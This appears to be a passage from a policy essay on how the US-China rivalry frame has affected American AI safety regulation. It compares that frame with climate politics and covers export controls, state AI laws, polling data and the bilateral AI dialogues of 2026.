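Apart from the dispute over chips, these companies and officials used China to argue for building more AI and restricting it less. American politicians made much the same use of China in climate policy. Senators rejected the Kyoto Protocol's emission limits partly because China had none. Obama and Biden cited China's progress when they asked for money to build clean energy.

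An argument for building more and regulating less can help the climate when it leads to more solar farms, but it may make AI more dangerous when it leads developers to build powerful models in a hurry.

The Trump administration's policy is the clearest example of the rivalry frame. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked a Biden order that required AI companies to report basic safety information (Arbel and Tokson 2026, *The AI Race Isn’t Real*). Sacks defended the decision by saying the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

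The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, begins by saying that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence", a line quoted in RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025). The plan recommends removing regulations, speeding up permits for data centres and discouraging state AI laws, but it also recommends research on how to understand and control AI models, and government tests for national security risks. The administration was willing to support safety work as part of the race, as long as that work placed few requirements on companies.

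### Whether the argument worked

California's SB 1047 would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz funded a website that told Californians the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, but his main stated objection was that it covered only the largest models, regardless of how people used them. A year later he signed a weaker law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

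Appeals to competition with China also failed to win a vote in Congress. An early version of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters, including Senator Ted Cruz, argued that a patchwork of state rules would help China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, in the same week that it voted to cut the clean-energy credits. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

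These cases fit the view that domestic interests matter more than how politicians describe a problem. Technology companies would have opposed costly rules even without a Chinese rival, and the rivalry did not stop many states from wanting to keep their own laws. R. David Edelman, who worked on technology policy in the Obama White House, calls the American talk of a race "a rationalization of policy" in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026). He thinks competition matters more to actual policy in China than in the United States. But a rationalisation can still affect policy if it makes a position easier to defend, as Sacks's remark about Biden's order did.

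### Chip controls as a safety measure

Export controls on chips are the best counterexample to the claim that rivalry works against safety. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Jason Matheny, who had helped prepare for the controls, had researched existential risk at the Future of Humanity Institute, which later published *Racing to the Precipice*. After ChatGPT appeared that November, some officials came to believe that AGI was close and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance.

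A large American lead could make everyone safer if it let American developers take more care. But export controls may not preserve such a lead. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026) says the gap between the best American and Chinese models narrowed from an estimated 12 to 14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening the controls. Without them, the gap might have narrowed faster. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at Brookings, thinks the controls slow Chinese developers now but also push China to build a chip industry that does not need American suppliers.

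The American government has also shown little sign that it would use a lead to slow down. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said the industry should slow its development so that safety measures could catch up. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly backed the idea. According to *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026), Trump replied a day later that the United States was ahead and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins".

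Washington has also treated the controls as something to bargain with. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of expert comments on their May 2026 summit, reports that the United States eased controls on some AI chips, including Nvidia's H200, as part of a wider de-escalation. Better trade relations would have been a poor reason to allow China access to such chips if officials had seen that access mainly as a safety problem.

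Some supporters of the controls wanted to reduce the danger from AI, so rivalry and safety can motivate the same policy. But the controls restrict China's developers, whereas SB 1047 would have restricted American ones. Similarly, Congress added stricter limits on Chinese involvement in clean energy in 2025 while cutting most support for wind and solar farms. It is easier to use a rivalry to justify rules for the rival than rules for domestic companies. The Biden administration had both kinds of rules at once, so the rivalry frame did not make domestic safety rules impossible.

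### The case for treating AI as a race

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival is at stake". He wanted the United States to spend a trillion dollars or more on computing and electricity to stay ahead of China. Soon afterwards he started an investment fund that mostly buys shares in energy, chip and data-centre companies and is now said to manage over $1.5 billion. He therefore profits if others accept his argument, though he may also have invested because he believed it.

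Amodei's version includes an offer to rival countries. In a 2024 essay he proposed that a group of democracies develop AI quickly while limiting rivals' access to chips. Authoritarian countries could share in the economic benefits if they became democratic, and would otherwise face a militarily superior coalition. The proposal is compatible with his later call to slow down if the coalition is far enough ahead to do so. But the Chinese government would probably see the offer as a demand that it give up power, which would give it a strong reason to catch up.

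NIPP (2026), from an American defence think tank, puts less weight on the technology. It says the two countries want different world orders, and that AI is a way to gain the power to shape them. It also argues that China protects its own market while benefiting from treaties that other countries enforce by law. Erickson and Collins had similar doubts about Chinese climate promises. Those doubts matter more for AI because a secret training run would be harder to detect than coal use, which outsiders can estimate from satellites and trade data.

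### The critics

In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under Biden, argues that it is misleading to picture a contest with one finish line and one winner. He thinks the United States and China are following different paths, though he does not deny that they compete. An earlier essay by Kahl and Mitre, *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, counted at least five races, including those to bring AI into the economy and into national security organisations.

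Chinese policy supports the claim about different paths. Transformer reports that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI and focuses on using AI throughout the economy. The government has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, which a serious state programme to build AGI would require. Chinese investment is also smaller. Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

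However, a country does not need to aim for AGI to catch up with those that do. If Chinese models are only a few months behind, American companies face close competition whatever Beijing plans. The critics have a better case against the idea that being first would bring permanent dominance. Asia Society points out that America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. The technology analyst Dan Wang, quoted by the Lowy Institute, also doubts that dominance would be permanent, but he still wants the United States to "win the AI future" by building more power plants and factories and using AI more widely.

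Ó hÉigeartaigh mainly worries that talk of a race could start one. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, offers a small piece of evidence. She was at a meeting in Shanghai when the White House released its plan for "global dominance". A Chinese participant said the plan made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

### What Americans tell pollsters about AI and China

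Most polls on the subject measure whether people think American leadership is important, which is easy to agree with. These include Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) and the RAND survey. Some polls measure whether people would give up part of that lead for safety. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports two such surveys by the polling company Change Research.

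| Survey | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025 | 2,000 adults | How important is it for the United States to be the world leader in AI development and use? (0 to 10) | 37% said 10, and 72% said 6 or more |
| RAND, spring 2025 | 2,000 adults | How concerned would you be if China became the world leader in AI? (0 to 10) | 38% said 10, and 72% said 6 or more |
| Pew, June 2026 | 3,488 adults | How important is it for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI? | 43% extremely or very, 34% somewhat, 22% not too or not at all |
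| Change Research, March 2025 | 2,299 registered voters | Stricter rules, even if American companies became less competitive? | Majority for stricter rules |
| Change Research, April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules, even if China might take the lead? | Majority for stricter rules |

RAND concluded that the public agreed with the White House that AI was a race the country must win. Its questions did not measure how much people would sacrifice to win it. In the Change Research surveys, most voters wanted both an American lead and safety rules, but chose the rules when they had to pick one. More Republicans supported regulation, even if it risked the American lead, than opposed it. Swartz gives no percentages for this choice, so the size of the majority is unclear.

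A poll reported in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) had a similar result. It is weaker evidence because a coalition of artists and musicians who want limits on AI commissioned it.

In Pew's survey, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats considered American leadership in AI extremely or very important. In the 2020 Asia Society poll, by contrast, Democrats were keener than Republicans to match China's clean-energy efforts. The difference suggests that people respond partly to what their own party wants to build. Pew's results also varied by age, with 56% of people aged 65 or over considering leadership extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30.

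Americans do not share their government's confidence that the United States is ahead in AI. Shortly after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was "trailing substantially", Pew Research Center found that 36% of Americans thought China was more advanced in AI, 12% thought the United States was, and a third were unsure.

In 2019, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published an early survey experiment that tested arguments about an AI arms race between the United States and China. All respondents read that analysts believed such a race was beginning. Some then read that America should invest heavily to stay ahead, some read a warning from Elon Musk that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, and some read the same warning with an appeal by the physicist Stephen Hawking to use AI for the good of everyone.

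*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of GovAI's survey report, found that only Musk's warning clearly changed opinions, reducing agreement with spending more on military AI by 27%. The argument for staying ahead had little effect, perhaps because all respondents had already been told about a race. On average, respondents weakly supported both more spending on military AI and cooperation with China, and their answers to the two questions were almost unrelated. The survey took place in 2018, before most people had used a chatbot, so attitudes may have changed since.

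### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments have continued to discuss AI risks while competing. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons (GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*). Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials supported these talks for competitive reasons, because the talks would reveal China's progress and weaknesses.

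Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that officials held the first of these discussions that September, as part of a round of trade talks. On 24 September, before meeting Xi in Washington, Trump played down the idea of new rules, writing that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ [Department of Justice]!" (Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026)). In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) noted the contrast between Trump's comments and what his officials were doing.

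By the end of Xi's visit, China and the United States had agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel to communicate about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The next round was due in November. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

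In early November, Trump said that he did not mind guardrails on AI if they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (2026)). On 16 November, his administration issued rules to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American computing power abroad (ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026)). Three days later, at a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen, he said that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026)). At the same summit, Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)), which is hard to reconcile with Trump's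 claim that China also opposed guardrails.

Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. His account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) leaves the scope unclear, since he referred at one point to "any military decisions" and at another to major operations. He saw no conflict between the agreement and the competition, and called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

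In 2014 Obama and Xi announced targets for their countries' emissions, but the AI agreements don't limit how fast either country develops more powerful models. China later suspended climate talks over Taiwan, and the AI dialogue could be just as fragile, since it began inside trade negotiations and could easily stop when they do.

### What writers on both problems conclude

*Notes from the other existential risk*, a 2026 essay by someone who has worked on climate change for most of their career, says that climate advocates were "(mostly) wrong about China". They had reason to see it as an obstacle, since it refused binding targets and helped to wreck the Copenhagen talks, but it now installs more renewable power than all other countries combined. The essay suggests that talk of an AI race may be a convenient excuse for American companies that want to avoid strict rules. The essay still advises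 against trusting China without checking, and notes that China remains the largest emitter.

The climate record supports much of this. But China helped the climate largely by pursuing its own industrial and energy interests. The same behaviour in AI would produce cheaper and more capable models, but not necessarily safer ones. For China to surprise people again, its leaders would need their own reasons for caution. They may have some, since a government so concerned with control at home has much to fear from uncontrolled AI.

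The essay also criticises climate advocates for treating 1.5°C of warming as a cliff edge, when the damage increases gradually. It argues that people make a similar mistake when they debate when AGI will arrive. The case for an AI race often depends on such a threshold, because a country can win permanently only if the race has an end.

*To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, a 2023 essay, offers hope that patient work can build support for AI safety as it did for climate policy. But it casts doubt on whether safe AI will ever become cheaper than unsafe AI, the way solar power became cheaper than coal. It suggests limits on nuclear weapons as a better model. It also notes that delays can make AI safer but mostly hold back clean energy, because regulations now block more wind and solar farms than coal plants.

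The doubt about cost may be overstated, since businesses will pay more for an AI system that does not leak their data or delete their files. They have less reason to pay for protection against a rare disaster that would mostly harm other people.

Both essays describe some advantages that AI safety has over climate policy. Only a few companies build frontier models, whereas billions of people cause emissions, and many AI developers openly acknowledge the danger. But *Notes from the other existential risk* points out that AI's potential benefits, such as new medicines, make restraint harder to argue for than it was with fossil fuels.
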